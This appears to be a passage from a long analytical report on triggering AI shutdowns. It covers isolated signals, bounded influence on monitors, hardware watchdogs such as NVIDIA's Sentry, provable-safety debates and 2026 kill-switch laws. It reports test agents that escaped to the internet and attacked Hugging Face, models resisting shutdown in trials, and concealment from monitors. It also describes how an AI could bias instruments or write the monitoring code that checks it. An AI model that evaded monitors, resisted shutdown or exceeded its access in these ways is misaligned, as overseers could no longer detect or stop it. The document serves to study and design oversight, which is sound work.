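People tend to weaken safety devices that keep getting in their way. Drivers had complained that the dead-man's system on the Waterfall trains caused strain injuries, which may be one reason some of them wedged the pedal. A company could make false halts less disruptive by pausing work and resuming it when permission returns, as Metere's system does. It could also make them rarer by sending permissions over a separate network that the AI's traffic can't overload. If it instead made each permission last 24 hours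 rather than five minutes, the longest the AI could keep running after permission was withdrawn would be nearly 280 times as long.

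## Can any triggering channel be kept out of the AI's reach?

A separate network for permissions and a sealed power meter are both attempts to put a channel beyond an AI's influence. In computer security, complete success has an exact definition, called noninterference. "Security Policies and Security Models", published by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982, defines it this way: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see.

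Goguen and Meseguer wanted to stop secrets leaking from users with a high security clearance to users with a low one. For a halt kernel, the untrusted system takes the place of the high-clearance users, and the kernel takes the place of the low-clearance ones. Treat the whole installation as a machine that starts in a fixed state and carries out a sequence of commands w, some from the AI and some from elsewhere. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without the AI's commands. The channel meets the definition if, for every possible w,

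what the kernel sees after w = what the kernel sees after purge(w).

A battery-powered clock inside the kernel's own case is out of the AI's reach. Isolating software on a shared computer is harder. In 2013 seL4's developers published a machine-checked proof of this kind of isolation, but it covers only information passed between programs through the machine's stored data. It doesn't cover timing, and a program that keeps a shared processor busy can still delay another program's messages.

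### Why a fully isolated signal detects nothing

Not every triggering channel should meet this standard, because a signal that the AI's actions can't change is the same whether the AI is doing its job or attacking a hospital.

Suppose an AI misbehaves in one hour out of 1,000, and a fully isolated signal halts it in 10 per cent of all hours. Over 10,000 hours, the AI misbehaves in ten and behaves well in 9,990. On average the signal halts it in one of the bad hours and 999 of the good ones. One halt in 1,000 therefore coincides with misconduct, which is the rate anyone would get by picking hours at random. Halting in half of all hours would stop five of the bad ones, at the cost of 4,995 good ones. Bayes' rule gives the general result. When P(halt | misconduct) equals P(halt | good conduct),

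P(misconduct | halt) = P(misconduct).

So a detector has to respond to the AI's conduct, and the AI can then affect the detector by changing its conduct.

A few triggers meet the strict standard. A timer can stop the system every evening at six, and a company can schedule a stop for maintenance or shut the system down when electricity gets too expensive. These stops limit how long misconduct can last, but they don't detect it. A company might also halt its AI because another laboratory has found a dangerous flaw in the same model. That news is evidence of danger because both copies share the flaw, but it doesn't depend on anything the company's own copy has done.

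Even these triggers stay isolated only if the AI cannot influence them. An AI that drafts the maintenance schedule, or argues successfully for a later stop, has influenced the timer. Expiring permissions combine both types of trigger, because the expiry works like a timer while the decision to renew depends on evidence about the AI's conduct.

### Influence only through conduct, and within a bound

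Under a more useful standard, the AI may affect a channel through the conduct that the channel measures, and anything else it does may shift the reading by no more than a known amount. For example, running more calculations should raise a power meter's reading, but the AI should not be able to change the meter's calibration. If the AI's activity warms the room and makes the meter drift, engineers should know the maximum drift.

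John Rushby's 1992 work on noninterference formalises policies under which information may flow from A to C only through B. Here, A is the AI, B is the electrical load and C is the meter.

The bound determines where to set the trigger. If the limit is 100 kilowatts and the AI can shift the reading by up to 5 without changing the real load, the kernel has to halt at a reading of 95 to be sure of catching a true load of 100. The AI could also push the reading up by 5, so a false halt is possible whenever the true load is above 90. In general, with a bound of β, the load has to stay 2β below the limit to rule out false halts, which is a nuisance when β is small and makes the channel useless when β is large.

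Al-Eryani applies the same idea to his simulated phone network. He gives each channel a coefficient b, the furthest that the adversary can move its reading, instead of sorting channels into trustworthy and corrupt. A counter that the adversary can't affect has b = 0, and a channel that it can forge freely has an infinite b. Accurate totals of figures that the adversary partly chose fall in between.

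When an adversary can shift all six phone channels by up to b, their combined effect can reach √6 × b, or about 2.45b. Two states that both fit the readings can then differ by about

D = 2 × 2.45b / 6.36 + 0.0009,

where 6.36 is the observability margin and the last term comes from ordinary noise. The margin is much larger than the 0.913 in the earlier example because the monitor no longer has to allow for channels that are completely false. As with noise, the monitor avoids false halts only if D fits into the gap of 0.10 below its trigger level.

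| Influence on each phone channel (b) | Spread of plausible loads (D) | Fits into the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.0085 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.0778 | Yes |
| 0.1288 | about 0.10 | Just |
| 1 | 0.7711 | No |

An overload is a deviation of 1, so the network can tolerate an adversary that shifts every phone channel by about 13 per cent of an overload, but not one that shifts them all by a full overload. Operators could write the 13 per cent figure into a specification and test equipment against it. But Al-Eryani's result comes from one small simulation, and he doesn't measure b for any real network.

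Engineers can estimate b for a meter by trying to disturb the meter, but nobody knows how to estimate it for an AI monitor that reads text. One well-chosen sentence might change the monitor's verdict from "dangerous" to "safe", so a cautious designer has to treat b as unlimited.

### What physical measurements reveal

The best candidates for a small b are instruments that the AI cannot reach through software. The table compares five of them and also includes Sentry, a hardware watchdog that NVIDIA announced in September 2026.

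| Channel | What it reveals | What it misses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on separate hardware | How much electricity the chips use | What the chips compute, and work done elsewhere | Every supply cable has a meter, and the AI can't recalibrate it |
| Network meter on separate hardware | How much data leaves, when, and to which address | What encrypted data means, and harm done inside the network | No connection bypasses the meter |
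| Timing watched by a separate chip | A program that runs for an unusual length of time | A harmful result that takes the usual time | The program is simple and regular |
| One-way data link | Nothing by itself; it carries another instrument's readings | False data that enters at the sending end | The hardware really is one-way |
| Physical inspection | Which chips, cables and meters are in the building | Changes between visits, and what the chips compute | The inspectors choose what to examine |
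| Sentry | Agents' requests, the responses, and attempts at access | Harm that the operator's rules permit | The rules are right and the watchdog's own software is secure |

Research on treaties gives some idea of how much the physical channels can establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could check what another is doing with its AI chips. It assumes the government being checked has the money and skill to cheat. Such a government differs from an AI in many ways, but like an AI, it chooses which work its chips do while someone else takes the measurements.

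They think it would probably be difficult to work out what a chip is computing from its power consumption when facing such an adversary. It might become feasible if the inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then collect power readings from work they had already identified. A halt kernel can still enforce a limit on total power without identifying the work.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside. A model can still exchange text with its users over the slow connection, but the chips can't efficiently help train a large model across several sites. Inspectors don't have to recognise forbidden training from its traces, because the slow connection makes it impractical. This limit would need only small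 changes to existing technology, though someone would have to check the cables.

Network monitoring can measure more than total traffic. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway that checks for sudden rises in activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. Software outside the agent can count all of these. Legitimate large transfers will set off the same alarms, so the thresholds have to suit the agent's job.

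The chip that monitors execution timing in *S3A* comes close to the usable standard on the machines it was designed for. *S3A* tests it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright. The chip can detect an intruder's program without analyzing it, because any extra code takes time to run.

Timing reveals less about a learned system, even one that runs very regularly. A neural network that runs a fixed series of calculations takes about as long to compute a command that steers a car into a wall as one that steers it around a corner. Timing could show that somebody had replaced the network's program, but not that the original network had given a dangerous command.

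### One-way links and inspections

A one-way data link, often called a data diode, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. Data can't travel backwards because the receiving end has no light source. A company could use one to carry command logs from the AI's servers to a separate archive. An AI that took over those servers could add false entries from then on, but it could not use the link to delete entries already in the archive.

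The sender also gets no confirmation that a message arrived. If the archive receives nothing for an hour, the AI may have been idle or the fibre may have come loose. Sending numbered messages at regular intervals solves this, provided the kernel halts the system when a number is missing. The link provides no way to check whether the messages are true.

Physical inspection has the advantage that software can't alter a chip in front of an inspector. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips that report their own location would need better protection first, because each chip signs its reports with a private key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

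Inspectors could also check a data centre's own register of what each chip had done. They would rerun some of that work in a facility both sides trusted and see whether it gave the declared results. For a halt kernel, this could expose an AI that did one job and recorded another. But the check happens after the work is done, so it works better as a condition for renewing permission than as an emergency trigger.

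Scher and Thiergart also review a design by Petrie and colleagues that puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, for example in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, but said most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. They also warn that many small data centres may be able to act together as one large one. An AI with access to several sites could therefore keep its power use below the limit at each.

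### NVIDIA's hardware watchdog

NVIDIA announced Sentry together with OpenShell, software that confines AI agents and enforces rules about what they may use. Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic, while the agents run on the server's main processors. Sentry is a reference design that other companies can use to build their own products.

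Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry can inspect an agent's requests and the responses, verify its identity, and control its access to data and tools. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry should keep working even if an agent escapes from its software enclosure or takes over the server, which couldn't be guaranteed for a monitor on the same server. NVIDIA also says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds. That would be far faster than a person could respond, but it helps only once Sentry has recognised a violation.

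The operator writes the rules that define a violation. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* points out that Sentry enforces predetermined boundaries and can't prevent every harmful action. Hardwareluxx says operators can add AI models to look for unusual behaviour. The separate processor would protect such a model from tampering, but the model would still judge text that the untrusted system wrote.

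According to Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026), NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face incident if OpenAI had used it in early evaluations. The claim has some basis. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes a supervisor that can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages and files through a server meant for distributing software, and a rule that let them download but not upload might have stopped this. But someone would have had to write that rule before anyone knew that agents would use the server this way. NVIDIA also sells the platform, and Boitano made the claim more than two months after the attack.

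Some hardware monitors check what is running inside the server as well as its traffic. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes an earlier product, Argus, which reads parts of a server's memory from the separate processor, without the server's cooperation. It can list new programs and network connections and compute a fingerprint of each running program. A changed fingerprint shows that somebody has altered a program, but an unaltered program can still do harm if the AI gives it harmful instructions.

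Separate hardware also runs software, and software has flaws. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that security researchers at Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2025. The flaw allowed a program to escape from its container, the compartment that separates it from other programs on a server. The toolkit is a different product from Sentry, but if a data centre buys its processors, confinement software and watchdog from one company, all three could fail from a common cause. Using a watchdog from another supplier would reduce that risk.

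### Harm within the limits

Even if all these channels worked perfectly, an AI could do harm without triggering any of them. Suppose a company asks an agent to write a payment program. The agent could write a sound version or one with a deliberate flaw that lets a stranger take money. Either version takes about the same time to write and goes to the same permitted server. The chips draw the same power, the files are nearly the same size, and an inspector finds the same equipment in the building. A kernel that reads only these instruments must therefore either halt both versions or let both through.

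This is the simplest form of truthful inducement. The AI doesn't have to falsify an instrument's reading if the harmful act produces a reading in the normal range. Adding instruments helps only if the harmful act produces a different reading on at least one of them.

Limits work much better against harm that requires a lot of data transfer or computation. If a company lets ten gigabytes a day leave its data centre, an AI would need 100 days to copy out its own weights in a one-terabyte file. The same limit would not stop it from stealing a password, which fits into a few dozen bytes. Training a new model or attacking thousands of computers at once also takes a lot of computation or traffic, but planting one flaw or persuading one official does not.

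In Al-Eryani's phone network, an adversary that created real load couldn't hide, because the load itself was the danger. Designers of a halt kernel can apply the same reasoning to each channel by listing the harms that can't happen without a large change in its reading, and relying on the channel only for those. For the remaining harms, they have to rely on error-prone monitors that read content, or on restrictions on what the AI may do.

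### When AI builds the instruments

Noninterference compares runs that begin from the same starting state, regardless of who prepared it. Suppose an AI wrote the software inside a power meter last year and made it report low values. If we delete everything the AI has done since then, the meter still reports the same low values, so the channel satisfies noninterference even though the AI controls it.

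This route is becoming more important because AI writes so much software. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that, by its own measurement, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure how much of that code belongs to monitoring systems or how carefully staff reviewed it. But a company would have to make a deliberate exception to keep AI out of the programs that collect logs, filter alarms and draw the charts on an operator's screen.

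An AI can weaken a triggering channel without intending any harm. An agent that tidies up monitoring software may find a rule that has raised 400 alarms in a year, all of them false, and propose deleting it. A busy reviewer would probably agree. If that rule was the only one covering a rare kind of attack, the channel can no longer report that attack, and nothing in the records looks suspicious.

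Reviewing the source code may not be enough, because the compiler that turns it into machine instructions can tamper with the result. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the login program. It also added the same tampering to any new compiler built with it, so the source code of both programs could be clean. Engineers can guard against this by building the program with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. On some processors, seL4's proof goes further by covering the machine instructions themselves. A halt kernel's proof could do the same, but it wouldn't cover the meter's software.

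*S3A* avoids most of the problem by assuming that changes are rare. Trusted engineers make them only in person, and most changes only adjust a few settings. Software for AI agents changes far more often. A company could still freeze the monitoring software before a new model gets access to it, and have people or an unrelated model write later repairs. The freeze couldn't last indefinitely, because known flaws would remain until somebody repaired them. For hardware, Scher and Thiergart note that few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes the supply chain easier to watch. Inspectors would need to confirm that each chip left the factory with its safety mechanism intact.

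An AI could also safely write some of this code if people could prove it correct. They would not have to trust the AI, because a proof is valid whoever writes it.

### The dispute over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro built a broad programme on this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over an AI more intelligent than people, because even an AI that could outwit any guard can't do what is mathematically impossible. A small program can check a proof mechanically, even when finding the proof is extremely hard. People could therefore let a powerful AI write both the software and the proof, then run the software only if a trusted checker accepted the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend such guarantees to hardware, including chips that detect tampering.

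*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out three components that a safety guarantee would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. A complete guarantee for a halt kernel would need a world model that covered the sensors, the cables, the operators and everything the AI might do to them.

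Andrew Dickson objects to this programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a physical system is really about someone's approximate description of it. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, nobody has a detailed enough description or could collect the data for one. He doubts that better AI will remove these obstacles soon enough. He also thinks a machine can't come with a guarantee the way a program can come with a proof, because someone has to inspect the actual machine and keep inspecting it.

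Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues already accept part of this, since they define their guarantee as relative to the world model. They allow the model to include uncertainty, and its builders can make it deliberately cautious. A defender could also point out that engineers rely on approximate models for every bridge and aircraft, with generous safety margins. But unlike the wind on a bridge, an AI might search for the one case in which the model and the world differ, as the adversary did in Al-Eryani's hidden-overload attack.

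Another reply is that it may be enough to prove that a few critical devices, such as machines that manufacture DNA, will reject dangerous requests. That would avoid having to model the whole world and greatly reduce what has to be proved. But people would still have to specify which requests are dangerous, and for some devices that is the hardest part.

OpenShell has a modest example of such a proof. One of its tools uses formal logic to check an agent's permissions against boundaries the operator has set. The tool either proves that the permissions stay inside the boundaries or finds a specific action that would cross them. This can catch a mistake that a person would miss in a long list of rules. But the tool works on a model of the permissions, so it can't detect a connection that the model leaves out. It also doesn't check whether the operator chose the right boundaries.

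The two sides disagree less about a halt kernel than about AI in general. Both could accept a proof that the kernel halts whenever its inputs meet the trigger condition. They would disagree about whether danger always shows up in those inputs, which depends on the kind of danger. For example, the claim that a kernel will halt the system if its chips draw more than 1,000 kilowatts relies on a short list of physical facts: power enters the building through two cables, each has a meter, the meters are accurate to within 2 per cent, and the AI can't write to them. An inspector can check each fact, and the rest follows by proof. Nobody can write a similar list for the claim that the kernel will halt the system if it is deceiving its operators.

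Dickson's point about inspection applies even to the power limit. If a technician later adds a third cable without a meter, the proof no longer describes the building. The company therefore has to keep checking the cables for as long as the AI runs there, and the inspectors should use their own equipment list instead of one the AI maintains.

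## What do proposed laws and official guidance say about the trigger?

In 2026 American lawmakers put forward several proposals on shutting AI systems down, including the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives and the AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate. California's governor has published recommendations for a state law. The European Union's AI Act is already law, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. All four require, or would require, some ability to stop an AI system, but they differ in who decides to use it.

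| Text | Who decides that a halt is due | Where the information mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, or the company itself | The company's incident reports |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own monitoring |
| California's recommendations | The company, or the state if the company refuses to act | Company reports, independent auditors and whistleblowers |
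| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The people who oversee the system in use | The system's output, and the tools and instructions its developer supplies |

### A federal order to stop

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the House bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In August, Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) still listed it as under deliberation. The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from producing output, and shut it down.

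The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
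- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but not until something on the list had happened. Lieu's office describes the bill as a power to halt a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". That description is broader than the text, because being able to cause harm isn't a covered incident.

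The Secretary would learn of most incidents from the company, which must report each one within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This works poorly for concealment, because a company can't report that its AI hid something until it finds out. Deaths and large losses are harder to miss, but people may not trace them to an AI. Hugging Face, for example, knew that someone had broken in but did not know who.

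The Secretary could also demand documents and open an investigation, but something would first have to prompt this. After a shutdown order, the bill requires the government to check that the company has obeyed, using an audit, data from the system, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. It requires no such check before the order. The government would therefore have independent evidence that the AI had stopped, but might have only the company's account of whether a shutdown was needed.

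Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Because the duty to report begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its AI less closely will have less to report. The Secretary must consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, which should encourage companies to admit to incidents they know about but gives them little reason to search for others.

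Once the Secretary orders a halt, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, so the halt continues by default. Before an order, the system keeps running if the company or the government says nothing.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion of this kind is sensible because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, as Palisade Research did in many trials. If every resistance they provoked were a reportable incident, the government would receive thousands of reports about systems that had endangered nobody, and companies would have a reason to test less.

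However, OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole evaluation. The exclusion applies to all four kinds of incident, including deaths and economic damage. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters can't have had this case in mind. They could close the gap by excluding only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

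Even without the exclusion, the 15-day deadline might have come too late. If OpenAI had treated the security alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the breach. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the deadline would have been 4 August.

California's advisers recommend cutting the state's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the 48-hour deadline, a report on the June alert would have been due on 29 June, 12 days before the breach began. But OpenAI's staff had decided that the alert didn't require them to stop the run, and a company that decides this may also decide it has nothing to report.

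### A button for the company to press

On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, as Anews reports in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill did not lose a vote and could still go through the ordinary procedure. But the day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills.

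Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. He says the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it. A company can respond sooner because it can see its own logs and act within minutes, while a government department would first have to learn what had happened. But the company loses revenue when it halts a product, and it relies on monitors and staff that the AI may be able to mislead.

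Paul objected to the breadth of the requirement. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action.

If halting a system would leave doctors without a tool they depend on, as in Paul's example, the people in charge will want strong evidence before they halt it, and that evidence may come too late. The House bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. This is the Simplex idea of switching to a simpler controller. A false halt does less harm when a dependable backup exists, so the company can halt on weaker evidence.

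### California and continuing verification

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order on AI that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order does not itself require a kill switch. Newsom acknowledged that the idea still needed defining. He said in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to".

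*Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the order asked for recommendations on a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis". Ongoing verification is better than a single certificate because AI companies keep changing their software. An auditor could order a practice shutdown every month, time it, and look for programs still running afterwards. That might expose leftover programs like those OpenAI was still shutting down days after it stopped ExploitGym.

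A drill of this kind tests whether the system stops when someone gives the command, but not whether anyone would know to give it. Other parts of the order are more relevant to recognizing when a shutdown is needed. Officials were to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI companies to carry out regular audits, and adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the events that companies must report. The reporting change would cover the case that the House bill may exclude.

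Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

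According to CalMatters, the state could overrule a company that refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If the eventual law keeps that condition, the state might have to wait when a company hasn't noticed the problem, because the company would not yet have refused to act.

The recommendations do offer the state some information that the company doesn't control. Independent auditors would test models, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. But auditors have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that they are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to evaluations itself. That would reduce the financial pressure, but the AI or the company could still mislead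 an auditor who sees only what they choose to show, as Volkswagen misled emissions regulators.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or the control of critical infrastructure, so a company's internal coding agents would not normally qualify, however capable they were.

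These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the AI Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This threshold is lower than the House bill's, which requires a listed event to have happened first. But whether the organisation has reason to suspend use will depend on what its staff can see, and much of that comes from the system itself and the developer's instructions.

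Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 15 requires protection against tampering by unauthorised third parties. Neither requires the developer to prevent the AI from altering the records, as a rule modelled on IEC 61511's separation requirement would.

Article 14 of the EU law says overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the experiments with pilots suggest that awareness alone won't prevent it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Either person can therefore prevent the action, much as one operator should be able to halt an AI.

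### Which should come first, the switch or the alarm?

The case for starting with the shutdown mechanism is practical. Even a perfect monitor is no use if the system can't be stopped, and a regulator can already test a shutdown procedure by using it. Nobody has an equally convincing test of whether a monitor would catch an AI that was choosing its actions to avoid detection. If regulators waited for one, companies could go years without a working way to shut their systems down.

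Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* offers some support for this. He found that most of the AI incidents he examined had no usable stop, usually for legal rather than technical reasons. A working switch is of little use if nobody has the right or the duty to press it, and legislation can provide both. However, studies of incidents tend to undercount successful stops, because an early stop can keep an event from becoming an incident.

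The argument against a legal requirement to have a shutdown switch is that the switch protects no one if nobody realizes they should use it. Such a requirement would not have changed the decision by OpenAI's staff to let ExploitGym continue after the June alert, and a certificate that the switch worked might even have made them more comfortable continuing.

A calculation shows when each argument is stronger. Let s be the chance that someone recognises the danger in time and orders a halt, and r the chance that the halt then works. The chance of stopping a dangerous system is s × r. The figures below are invented.

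| Situation | Danger recognised in time (s) | Halt works (r) | Dangerous systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak switch | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Good switch | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Nearly perfect switch | 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| Good switch, somewhat better detection | 60% | 90% | 54% |

When the switch is weak, improving it brings by far the largest gain. Once it works nine times in ten, a modest improvement in detection helps more than making the switch nearly perfect. Lawmakers can therefore reasonably start with the switch, as long as they go on to address detection.

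Lawmakers could also improve the trigger without waiting for better monitors. They could require companies to report certain observable events, such as an agent reaching a network its developer had placed off limits, whether or not staff consider them dangerous. OpenAI's staff saw evidence of forbidden internet access around 26 May. Under such a law, with a 48-hour deadline and no exclusion for tests, the government would have received a report about six weeks before the breach.
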